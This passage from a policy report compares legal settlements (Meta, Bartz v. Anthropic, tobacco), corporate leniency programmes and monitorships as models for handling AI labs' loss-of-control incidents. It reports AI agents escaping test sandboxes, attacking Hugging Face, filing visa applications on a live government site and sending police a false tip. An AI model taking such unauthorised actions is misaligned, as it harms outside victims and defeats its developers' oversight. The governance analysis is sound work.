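Meta also obtained a covenant covering future conduct. Meta plans to find children who lie about their age by training a model on data about users it knows to be under 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts collecting and using such data without a parent's consent, and state attorneys general can enforce it. So the states were asking Meta to do something they might later have sued it for.

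They dealt with this by promising not to sue under COPPA, or similar state laws, over past or future use of children's data solely to improve how Meta detects and removes users under 13. The promise does not cover using the data for advertising, marketing or tuning Meta's algorithms. Joshua Wurtzel, a lawyer at Schlam Stone & Dolan, said the protection would not apply if Meta used the data outside those limits. The FTC, which is COPPA's main enforcer, did not sign and can still sue.

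In return, Meta has to build and test a prototype of the model within a year. That duty depends on the covenant and on the FTC keeping its current COPPA enforcement policy. If the FTC withdrew the policy, Meta could stop work on the prototype even though the states had honored the covenant. A government should avoid making a safety duty depend on an agency it does not control.

The covenant is a sensible trade on the whole, because it is narrow and given in exchange for something specific. Its weakness is that Meta may keep some children's data while it develops the model, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether an engineer used the data for something else. Peter Jackson, a data lawyer at Greenberg Glusker, thought the age-checking terms looked like the product of a "heavy, and perhaps hasty, negotiation".

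An AI developer could plausibly ask for something similar. OpenAI's logs of the July attack may contain some of the Hugging Face data that its agents reached. The logs would be useful for training software to detect future attacks, but keeping a victim's data could lead to a lawsuit. California could promise not to sue over that one use, but Hugging Face would have to make its own promise.

A court could refuse to enforce a wider promise. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code makes contracts unenforceable if they exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud, willful injury or violation of the law. Courts have applied the section mainly to future wrongdoing, and people can still settle claims over past conduct. The Meta covenant applies only "to the fullest extent permitted by law", which suggests its drafters saw some risk.

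### Five billion dollars that depends on competitors

Meta owes the last $5.3 billion only if its rivals accept similar duties. According to Meta's summary, YouTube and TikTok must each adopt a one-hour daily limit for teenagers, a nighttime block and age checks, and must each pay an amount matching the $5.3 billion. Meta would owe half of its money if YouTube paid and the other half if TikTok paid.

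ComplexDiscovery found that the agreement also names Snap as a competitor that has to adopt the measures, though only companies with annual profits above $10 billion have to pay. A rival can adopt the measures by making an enforceable commitment, by obeying a law that requires them, or by acting voluntarily under an independent auditor's review. The rival must also accept an outside audit for at least five years.

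Some of Meta's duties would become stricter if its rivals joined. Its default limit for teenagers would fall from two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram to one hour on each app, and the nighttime block would start at 10 pm instead of midnight.

This arrangement makes suing Meta's rivals more profitable for the states. If they got $5.3 billion from TikTok, Meta would owe them another $2.65 billion. Calvert thinks the clause may push Google and TikTok to settle early, and reports that some critics call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation". The critics have a point, because the states now earn a bonus for imposing Meta's preferred rules on its competitors. But Meta also reasonably claims that teenagers who hit a limit on one app will open another.

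Meta does not seem to expect to pay the conditional bonus soon. It said it would record an expense of about $10 billion for the whole agreement. That is roughly what $12.7 billion spread over ten years is worth today at 5% interest, which leaves nothing for the bonus.

OpenAI would probably like such a clause, since its main public defense is that every major lab has the same problem. California could agree to one at little risk if OpenAI's basic duties applied from the start and only extra payments or stricter limits depended on Anthropic and Google agreeing too. If the duty to contain test agents also depended on them, one competitor's refusal would leave every lab's agents as poorly contained as before.

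### A copyright settlement that covers only the past

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors against the developer of the Claude models, ended in a much narrower release. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, which copyright law allows, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. A jury could have awarded up to $150,000 per book for willful infringement, or about $72 billion in total.

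The authors and publishers released only their claims over Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025. They gave Anthropic no license to train on their books in the future. They also kept any claims over the output of Anthropic's models, so an author whose novel Claude reproduced at length could still sue.

The release also covers only books on an agreed list. Alsup declined to approve the deal when he first saw it, partly because the lawyers had not finished the list, and gave preliminary approval later that month. The owner of a pirated book missing from the list gets no money but keeps any claims against Anthropic, so the company could still be sued over that book.

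Even a release like this lets the company keep a lasting benefit from its past conduct. Anthropic had to destroy its pirated files, but it did not have to retrain any model that had learned from them. Claims over that past training have been released for the listed books, and the company still earns money from the models. California would have to decide whether OpenAI could keep a similar benefit if its agents had learned useful hacking techniques during an escape.

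### The tobacco settlement

Tobacco companies needed a much broader release than this in 1998. Cigarettes cause cancer years after they are sold, and the companies intended to keep selling them. The states were suing to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. If the release had covered only the past, they could have sued again every year for that year's hospital bills.

In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette makers. The states released almost every civil claim over the companies' past conduct related to tobacco. For future conduct, they released only claims for money arising from the use of tobacco products made in the ordinary course of business, including claims for health care costs. The companies agreed to pay roughly $206 billion over the first 25 years, to keep paying after that, and to accept limits on advertising.

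This release also covered more claimants. As far as their legal powers allowed, the states released the claims of their cities, counties, hospital districts and public schools, whereas the Meta agreement left school districts free to sue. They also released suits by private parties who sought relief on behalf of the general public. OpenAI's lawyers would very much want that last clause. The four advocacy groups now suing five AI developers are private parties seeking an order to protect the public, so the clause might let California end their case against OpenAI without their consent.

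But the tobacco release did not stop individual smokers from suing, or the federal government, which had not signed. The government sued the companies in 1999, and in 2006 a judge found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. States could still ask a court to stop future misconduct, though they could not collect damages for it.

The drafters also provided that the signing companies' payments could fall if they lost enough of the market to companies that had not signed. States could protect themselves by passing and enforcing laws that made the non-signing companies set aside money for future claims. Meta's deal is similar in that Meta pays less if its rivals stay out.

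A tobacco-style release would be a bad bargain for a state that wants safer AI testing. It would remove the threat of damages for the next incident and leave only whatever penalties the settlement set for breach. A developer that had paid once would have little fear of another lawsuit, and so would lose much of its reason to be careful.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 2025 | Meta decree, 2026 | Tobacco settlement, 1998 |
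|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave up claims | Owners of about 480,000 listed books | 51 attorneys general | 46 states, D.C. and five territories, with their cities, counties and public bodies |
| Past claims released | Copying and training with listed books up to 25 August 2025 | Known and unknown claims arising from the alleged conduct | Almost any civil claim related to tobacco |
| Future claims released | None | Use of children's data to detect users under 13 | Claims for money over ordinary tobacco products |
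| Claims that survive | Unlisted books, new copying, anything the models write | Criminal, antitrust, securities, private and school-district claims | Criminal charges, smokers' own suits, requests for orders to stop misconduct |
| Money | About $1.5 billion | Up to $16.7 billion, about $5 billion of it conditional | About $206 billion over 25 years |

### New Mexico's objection

New Mexico stayed out of the Meta deal because it had already won in court. In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August a judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. In *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, Gioino (2026) reported that Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, thought the settlement was weaker than what New Mexico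 had secured. The settlement does not ban romantic and sexualized AI chatbot conversations with minors, and it has weaker protections against adults who target children in private messages.

The amounts differ even more. New Mexico's awards come to about $440 per resident, while California will get $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or $38 to $53 per resident. An appeal by Meta could reduce New Mexico's awards but not California's settlement payment. It would have to cut the awards by almost 90% to bring them down to California's level per resident.

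The settling states argue that they got protection sooner and for far more children. In *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office promised changes to the apps within months and quoted Bonta saying "right now, no more waiting". New Mexico had its verdict five months before the others settled, which weakens the argument about speed. But the Oakland trial involved only four states, so even a complete victory there would have left most of the country waiting for other trials and appeals.

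Their argument about reach is better. In April Meta threatened to pull its apps out of New Mexico if it had to comply with the state's court order, but it could hardly leave 47 states. Torrez called the national deal "real progress" and said it adds momentum to the effort to protect children online. His victory in March probably helped the other states get the terms they did, since it showed Meta what a jury might do.

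California has less reason to accept weaker terms from OpenAI in exchange for wider reach. Meta can set a two-hour limit for teenagers in Ohio and none in New Mexico, but OpenAI cannot sensibly run a secure sandbox for California and an insecure one for everyone else. A California court's order on how OpenAI tests its models would therefore protect people everywhere in practice. New Mexico's nuisance ruling is also mildly encouraging for Bonta because it is a recent example of a court applying nuisance law to software, though it comes from a trial judge in another state and binds no one in California.

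### An incident found after signing

Suppose a developer's test agents broke into a California county hospital's records in June 2026 and nobody noticed. The developer settled with the state in March 2027, and the hospital found traces of the break-in that September. Could the state still sue over it?

Under a release like the one in *Bartz*, the state could probably still sue over the hospital break-in. The *Bartz* plaintiffs released claims only over named books. If the settlement had likewise released only the incidents named in an attached schedule, the break-in would not be covered and the state would have kept its claim. A cutoff date alone would not have preserved the claim, since the break-in happened before signing.

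Under the Meta wording, whether the release covers the hospital break-in would depend on the complaint. If the state had sued over a single attack on another company, the break-in would probably fall outside the release. If the state had sued over a program of careless testing, as Bonta has, the developer would argue that any claim over the break-in was an unknown claim arising from the alleged conduct, and would probably win. The state could still bring criminal charges if it could prove a crime, and the hospital could file its own suit.

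A tobacco-style release would almost certainly end the state's claim. It might also end the hospital's, because the tobacco states tried to release the claims of their counties and hospital districts. If the agents broke into the hospital's records again in April 2027, a month after the settlement, the state could ask a judge to make the developer stop but could not collect damages for either break-in.

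The answer might change if someone at the developer had known about the June break-in and hidden it. Courts can set aside a release obtained by fraud, but the state would have to prove what the employee knew and that the developer had a duty to disclose the break-in. That can take years, and a judge may be reluctant to reopen a final judgment.

A state can avoid most of this trouble by asking the developer to list every loss-of-control incident it knows of, promise in writing that the list is complete, and accept that the release covers nothing else. The developer would then have a strong reason to search its logs before signing, because the state could no longer sue over any incident the developer reported.

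## Leniency for developers that report their own incidents

A state that is negotiating a settlement with a developer can demand a list of its incidents. But most incidents never lead to a lawsuit, because nobody outside the company hears of them. To learn about these incidents, a government can offer a conditional amnesty, promising in advance to be lenient with any company that comes forward. In November 2026 the White House began moving toward such a promise for AI-driven cyberattacks. American prosecutors and regulators have offered similar deals to price-fixers and polluters for decades, on much more detailed terms.

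### The White House turns from threats to leniency

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump formed in the autumn of 2026 to shape federal AI policy, began with a threat. In early October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on live websites without permission. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August.

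On 9 October the task force replied that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that delay would "not be tolerated". Eastland (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify the consequences. The task force held its first formal meeting six days later and discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It did ask Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, to build a system for labs to warn the government of breaches early.

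In November the task force took a softer line, recommending that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith would get at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility. The task force argued that existing cybersecurity standards may be out of date because AI has made attackers more capable.

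It is unclear whether this offer covers developers whose models carry out the attacks. "Companies affected by" an attack seems to mean victims such as Hugging Face. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story on the task force's 12 November meeting, also separates the two groups. Officials discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and, separately, how banks, power companies and other critical services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. But LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) took the policy to mean that regulators should not crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

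The narrower reading seems more likely, and it would exclude many incidents. Federal guidance from October separates cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system causes the problem. (A control incident is close to what earlier sections called a loss-of-control incident.) OpenAI's July attack was both. Anthropic's visa applications were only a control incident, so a policy that forgives "cybersecurity incidents" might not help a lab that reported something similar.

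Bloomberg reported on 7 December that a forthcoming presidential memorandum would tell agencies to review their policies so that they could limit the liability of people and companies who voluntarily report a vulnerability or incident to repair or prevent damage. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, adds that the memorandum would cover incidents that no law requires a company to disclose. Companies would remain responsible for cleaning up and for preventing a recurrence. Agencies would have 12 months to act, so the protection might not yet exist for a company that reported an incident in January 2027.

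Neither version binds a state attorney general or a private plaintiff. A president can tell federal agencies how to use their discretion, but a memorandum cannot cancel claims under state law or take away a victim's right to sue. If OpenAI had reported the July attack under this policy, Bonta could still have brought both of his claims.

The memorandum would build on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which does bind private plaintiffs because Congress passed it. That law protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat information and monitoring their own networks, but not from lawsuits over the break-in itself. It expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

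### Price-fixers, corporate criminals and polluters

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has run the best-known American leniency program since 1978. It promises not to prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, or that company's cooperating employees. At first the program attracted about one application a year. In 1993 the division made leniency automatic for a company that confesses before any investigation and meets the conditions, and applications soon passed one a month. To qualify, a company must report promptly, tell everything it knows, stop the price-fixing, compensate victims and improve its internal controls, and it must not have forced others into the cartel.

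A cartel's victims can still sue a member that confessed in exchange for leniency. Antitrust plaintiffs normally collect three times their loss, and each cartel member is liable for the harm that all of them did. Under a 2004 statute, a company that has leniency and helps the plaintiffs owes only the actual losses from its own sales. This is a good model for AI incidents, because the company pays less in return for helping the people it harmed.

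The program also seems to deter cartels. Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), tracked cartel discoveries between 1985 and 2005. Discoveries jumped after the 1993 reform and then fell below their earlier level, which is consistent with the division catching more cartels at first and fewer companies forming them later. But the program depends on each cartel member's fear that another will report first. A developer whose agents escape from a sandbox usually has no accomplice, so the pressure to confess has to come from employees, victims and outside investigators.

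The Justice Department's Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy, which it extended across the department in March 2026, covers other corporate crimes. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its crime before the government is about to find out, cooperates fully, fixes the problem and has no aggravating circumstances, such as a recent similar conviction. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate the victims, and the department publishes its decision. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can get a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, with no monitor and a fine up to 75% lower.

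The policy offers immunity from criminal charges, but an AI developer gains little from immunity to a hacking charge that prosecutors probably could not prove. The policy would become far more valuable to developers if Congress passed the Hawley-Murphy bill.

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) audit policy, which dates from 1995 and took its current form in 2000, is a closer equivalent. It covers careless violations as well as deliberate ones, and it applies to companies that know much more about their own operations than the regulator does. An EPA penalty usually combines an amount for the seriousness of the violation with the amount the company saved by breaking the rule. If a factory skipped a $300,000 filter and polluted a river, the EPA might demand the $300,000 in savings plus $500,000 for the seriousness of the pollution. Under the audit policy, the agency waives all of the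 $500,000 if the factory meets nine conditions, but it normally still collects the savings.

The company must discover the violation voluntarily, through a regular audit or compliance system. If it meets every other condition but found the violation by luck, it gets 75% off instead. It must tell the EPA within 21 days and before the agency or an outsider would probably have found the violation. It then normally has 60 days to fix the problem, and must cooperate with the agency and take steps to prevent a recurrence. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or broke an existing order or agreement, and repeats of a similar violation at the same site within three years.

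OpenAI would probably have failed this test over the July attack, since Hugging Face disclosed it first. The October federal guidance would arguably class the stray internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May as a control near-miss, meaning an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident, though reporting one is voluntary. The EPA's 21 days start when any employee has reasonable grounds to think a violation may have occurred. If a similar rule had applied to near-misses, OpenAI would have had to report by mid-June, before the attack, to earn leniency.

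### What happened to firms that reported themselves

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the business professor Michael Toffel and the law professor Jodi Short studied the audit policy by comparing facilities that had reported their own violations with similar facilities that had not, before and after the reports. The reporting facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted inspections away from them, and the improvements suggest this was justified.

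This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that leniency caused the improvement. The companies chose to report, and a company that has just hired a conscientious manager is likely both to report its violations and to improve its compliance. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), also found that the violations companies disclosed under the policy tended to be minor, often failures of reporting or record-keeping. A lab might likewise report its agents' minor escapes but not a serious one.

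An earlier paper by Short and Toffel, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled them out for special scrutiny. It also found some evidence that state laws granting immunity encouraged companies to report, but none that laws letting companies keep their audit documents secret had the same effect.

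The 2010 study *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* tracked facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if they were under heavy surveillance or had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so.

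That last result is the most worrying for AI policy because leniency seems to work best on companies that were fairly responsible to begin with, and a government has little reason to assume that a developer with 80 losses of control is one of them. The findings about inspections are just as important, since nobody currently inspects AI labs the way the EPA inspects factories.

### Amnesty for the telephone companies

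In 2008 Congress gave American telephone companies an amnesty and required nothing from them in return. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some of them had helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without warrants. The program became public in December 2005, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits, the best known being *Hepting v. AT&T*.

Under the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, a court had to dismiss a suit against a phone company for helping with warrantless surveillance if the attorney general certified that the company had received written assurance that the president had authorized the program and that it was lawful. The immunity covered help given between September 2001 and January 2007. Judge Vaughn Walker dismissed the main group of cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. The act also barred states from investigating the companies over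 their help, which the White House's AI memorandum cannot do for AI developers.

The companies paid nothing, admitted nothing and took on no new duties in return, not even a promise to ask for a warrant next time. Supporters argued, with some justification, that the companies had trusted a written assurance from the government during an emergency, and that punishing them would make others refuse to help in the next one. An AI developer that runs a careless test has no such excuse. The amnesty also ended the lawsuits before they could establish what the companies had done.

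A bill now before the Senate raises a similar worry. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act would limit both major technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, thinks the bill could make a bad problem much worse. Such a statute would constrain Bonta in a way that a White House recommendation cannot.

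| Program | What the government forgives | What the company must do | Who can still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust leniency | Criminal charges for the first cartel member to confess | Report promptly, cooperate, compensate victims | Victims, for reduced damages if the company helps them |
| Justice Department self-disclosure policy | Criminal charges | Report early, cooperate, fix the problem, give up profits | Victims, states and other regulators |
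| EPA audit policy | The part of the penalty that reflects seriousness | Meet nine conditions, including a 21-day deadline | Private plaintiffs and, usually, states |
| Telephone immunity, 2008 | Lawsuits over past help with surveillance | Nothing | Nobody, over the help the act covers |
| White House plan, 2026 | Some federal regulatory liability | Report voluntarily and in good faith | States and private plaintiffs |

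### Whether forgiveness makes companies careless

Supporters of leniency point to how the public has learned of recent incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, lists independent research and disclosures by AI firms, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already have legal reporting duties, but these did not bring the incidents to light. California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. AI firms have often disclosed their agents' other breakouts weeks or months late.

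Lawyers give companies good reasons not to report incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report may lay out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details could help other labs prevent the next incident, but they could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor win a case. In 1994, the law professor Jennifer Arlen argued that a company liable for every crime its employees commit may look less hard for those crimes, because looking creates evidence against it. Similarly, a lab that reads its agents' logs closely will find more escapes than a lab that doesn't, and it will look worse in court.

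Critics reply that a company expecting forgiveness has less reason to prevent incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this side in a television interview on 21 September. He described AI labs warning of a 10% chance of an extinction-level event while asking the government to take over their liability, and said "we will not do that". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) also quotes him calling such a liability shield "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack and said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

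The two positions are compatible in principle, because Bessent refused a general shield from liability for future harm, while the November proposal offers leniency after a company reports a particular incident. But Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argue that existing liability law will keep AI safe better than new rules would, and Eastland found legal experts who already doubt that the law is strong enough. If the administration relies on liability instead of new rules, each exception to liability weakens its safety policy more than it would alongside such rules.

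Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a government can encourage companies to report without encouraging carelessness. A company that reports should pay slightly less than it would expect to pay by staying quiet, which is the full penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose the penalty for a serious escape is $100 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, so that hiding the escape costs $20 million on average. If a company that reports pays $19 million, it will prefer to report and will still have nearly the same reason to prevent escapes. If it pays nothing, the penalty gives it no reason to prevent them.

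For AI labs, the low chance of discovery weakens the incentive to report. If that chance is 2% and the penalty is $100 million, a company will report only if doing so costs it less than $2 million, which would hardly trouble a developer of OpenAI's size. The government must then choose between very small penalties for companies that report and getting no reports, unless it can raise the chance of discovery. Outside inspections would do that, which fits Short and Toffel's finding that inspected facilities reported more of their own violations.

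Private lawsuits can give a company reason to hide an incident even if the government would waive its whole penalty for reporting. Suppose the penalty is again $100 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, but victims could also win $30 million if they learned of the escape. Reporting would cost the company $30 million, while hiding would have an expected cost of $26 million (20% of $130 million). The White House plan could easily fail in this way because it forgives only federal penalties.

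### Conditions that answer the critics

Most of the critics' worry goes away if the government forgives only the punishment and a developer that reports still has to pay something. The EPA's practice of taking back the money a company saved by breaking the rules would suit AI testing well. If a lab saved $5 million by running agents in a cheap sandbox, it should lose the $5 million even if it reports an agent's escape the same afternoon. It should also compensate anyone its agents harmed, as the Antitrust Division requires of companies that seek leniency.

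A reporting deadline that starts at discovery rewards a lab for slow detection. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about the incident in early October. Under a 21-day rule, Anthropic would probably have qualified for leniency even though more than two months had passed since the tip. Leniency should therefore also depend on whether the lab had adequate monitoring at the time, much as the EPA gives its full discount only to companies that find violations through a proper system.

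Someone outside the company would have to judge whether the monitoring was adequate. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts check developers' safety claims using deep, secure access to private information. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A government could use these levels to create a safe harbor, reducing penalties only for developers that had passed an audit at a given level before the incident. This condition would answer the critics better than any other, because developers would have to take care in advance and the audits would make a hidden escape more likely to be discovered.

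The rule on repeat violations needs more thought than it got in environmental law. A factory that spills the same chemical twice in three years is probably negligent, but a careful lab running thousands of agents may still have many small escapes in a year. If a second escape disqualified the lab from leniency, it would report the first and hide the rest. It would be better to shrink the discount with each repeat incident and remove it entirely only when the lab had failed to fix a flaw it had already reported.

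Developers will also ask to keep their incident reports secret. Short and Toffel's results give a government some reason to refuse, since secrecy laws did not produce more disclosures. The government could instead agree that a report would not itself be evidence of fault, while leaving plaintiffs free to prove the underlying facts by other means.

Leniency would work for the claims that developers now fear most only if state attorneys general joined. Bonta could publish a policy for his own office without waiting for Congress, promising lower penalties under the competition statute to developers that reported early and met these conditions. He could not make promises for Hugging Face or the advocacy groups, but a developer deciding in 2027 whether to report an escape would at least know what California would do about it.

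## How monitors are chosen, paid and given access

Attorneys general employ few engineers, so a state that settled with an AI lab would probably rely on a monitor to check whether the lab keeps its promises. This can work, but a lot depends on who picks and pays the monitor and which files the monitor may open.

### From appointment to final report

In a typical agreement with the Justice Department, the company proposes about three candidates, and prosecutors choose one or ask for more names. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the federal prosecutor for New Jersey, picked John Ashcroft, his former boss as attorney general, to monitor the medical device maker Zimmer. Zimmer expected to pay Ashcroft's firm between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months' work. The department tightened the process after the resulting scandal, and since 2008 a committee has had to review the candidates and a senior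 official in Washington has had to approve the choice.

The monitor then writes a work plan, and the company and the prosecutors comment on it. At OpenAI, the monitor might plan to inspect every sandbox the company uses for hacking tests and interview the people who configure them. The monitor can't go beyond the agreement, so if the agreement covered only "cybersecurity testing", OpenAI could refuse questions about how it trains its models.

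During the review, the monitor reads records, visits offices and talks to staff. The company normally has to cooperate, though it can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. The monitor is not the company's lawyer, so an employee who admits something to the monitor can't count on attorney-client privilege to keep it from prosecutors.

The monitor usually delivers a first report with recommendations some months into the job. Companies often see a draft and can correct factual errors, which is fair but also lets them press for milder conclusions. The company then has a few months to carry out the recommendations. If it thinks one is too burdensome, it can propose another way to reach the same goal. If the company and the monitor can't agree, prosecutors decide. After one or more follow-up reviews, the monitor certifies in a final report whether the company's controls are good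 enough to prevent similar misconduct.

The whole process usually takes 18 to 36 months, according to Ford and Hess's *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (2009). A frontier AI developer may replace its main models several times in that period, so a recommendation about one model's safeguards could be obsolete before the follow-up review.

Ford and Hess interviewed monitors, regulators and compliance consultants, and concluded that choices made at each stage of the process left monitorships much less ambitious than the government's announcements suggested. Companies complain instead that monitors run up huge bills. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division responded by capping hourly rates and requiring prosecutors to approve a budget. These limits are a reasonable protection against bills like Zimmer's, although a tight budget can also stop a monitor from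 following up something unexpected.

Most monitors' reports stay confidential, as HSBC's did. Ford and Hess describe a problem with this secrecy in an earlier kind of monitorship, the trusteeships that courts imposed on labor unions controlled by organized crime. The trustees issued no public reports and had very little contact with one another, so each had to work out a strategy alone. The first monitor of an AI lab will have no predecessor to learn from, and the next monitor won't be able to learn from the first one's reports if they stay confidential.

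### The auditor in the Meta judgment

The Meta judgment gives the monitor's job to an "independent auditor", who works with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general to decide whether Meta is keeping its promises. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reported that Meta whistleblowers and others saw the auditor as a key part of the settlement, though nobody thought the arrangement perfect. New Mexico could not get similar enforcement in its own court order against Meta. Each of the auditor's main terms has a weakness.

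Meta and the states choose the auditor jointly, which stops Meta from hiring a friendly firm. But either side can veto a candidate, so the one they agree on may be the one least likely to cause trouble. Joint selection can also cause delay. The judgment took effect on 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), and the auditor was due within 60 days, by late October. Press coverage since then does not appear to have named one. Meta has until late February to change its apps, and an auditor who arrives after that will be too late to measure how teenagers used them before the changes. A settlement with an AI developer should let the judge pick the monitor if the two sides miss the deadline.

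Meta pays the auditor. A firm that hopes for more work from Meta, or from other companies that might need an auditor, has a reason to be lenient. This is an old problem that economists have studied well.

The auditor reports five times. If the reports are annual, they will cover only half of the ten years over which Meta pays the states, and Meta changes its apps constantly, so a lot can happen between reports. AI labs move even faster. OpenAI's agents set up their message board in May and attacked Hugging Face in July, so the whole episode could easily have fallen between two annual reports.

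**Access.** California promised that the auditor would have "expansive access to information and resources", according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The auditor can see raw data and internal documents, and can talk to the attorneys general directly. The raw data is especially valuable. If Meta reported that its two-hour limit had worked on 99% of teenagers' accounts, that figure would leave out a 14-year-old who had claimed to be 25. With the raw data, the auditor could look for such users by checking for accounts that are registered to adults but post mostly about homework.

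The exception for legally privileged material leaves a large gap in a monitor's access, because companies often have lawyers run the investigation after something goes wrong and then treat the results as privileged. In the search antitrust case, the Justice Department accused Google of teaching employees to copy lawyers on ordinary business emails so that it could withhold them later. OpenAI's most honest account of what happened in July might be in a memo to its general counsel. A settlement can't sensibly abolish the privilege, but it can make the company list every document it withholds and let a neutral lawyer check the list. It can also require engineers to write a separate factual record of each incident, outside lawyers' control.

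The public gets only a summary of the auditor's reports. Full reports could expose trade secrets or help people get around the age checks, so some secrecy makes sense. But parents and researchers will have no way to tell whether a mild summary reflects a mild report. The six attorneys general will be the only outsiders who can challenge the summary, and voters may replace several of them before the last report arrives. It would help if the summary had to include a separate verdict on each duty, how the auditor tested it, and what Meta refused to hand over.

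### An experiment with auditors' pay

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where from 1996 a court required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution and filed a report with the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this system, run with the regulator's help.

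The original system already had some safeguards. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and they could buy a report for as little as $200, while a proper audit of a typical plant in the study, usually a textile factory, cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

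The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

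| | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picked the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
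| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

The last two rows show how the cheating worked. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, most of them only slightly below it. The repeat checks found that 59% of plants were over the limit. Auditors presumably invented readings just under the limit because these cleared the plant without looking suspicious.

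Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, where they no longer had a client to please. This is the most persuasive result in the study because it shows that the new system didn't just attract more honest firms.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The drop was clear for water pollution but not for air, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflated the average effect, and capping the most extreme readings cut it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Accurate reports presumably changed behavior because the regulator was willing to act on them. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear, since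 the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit.

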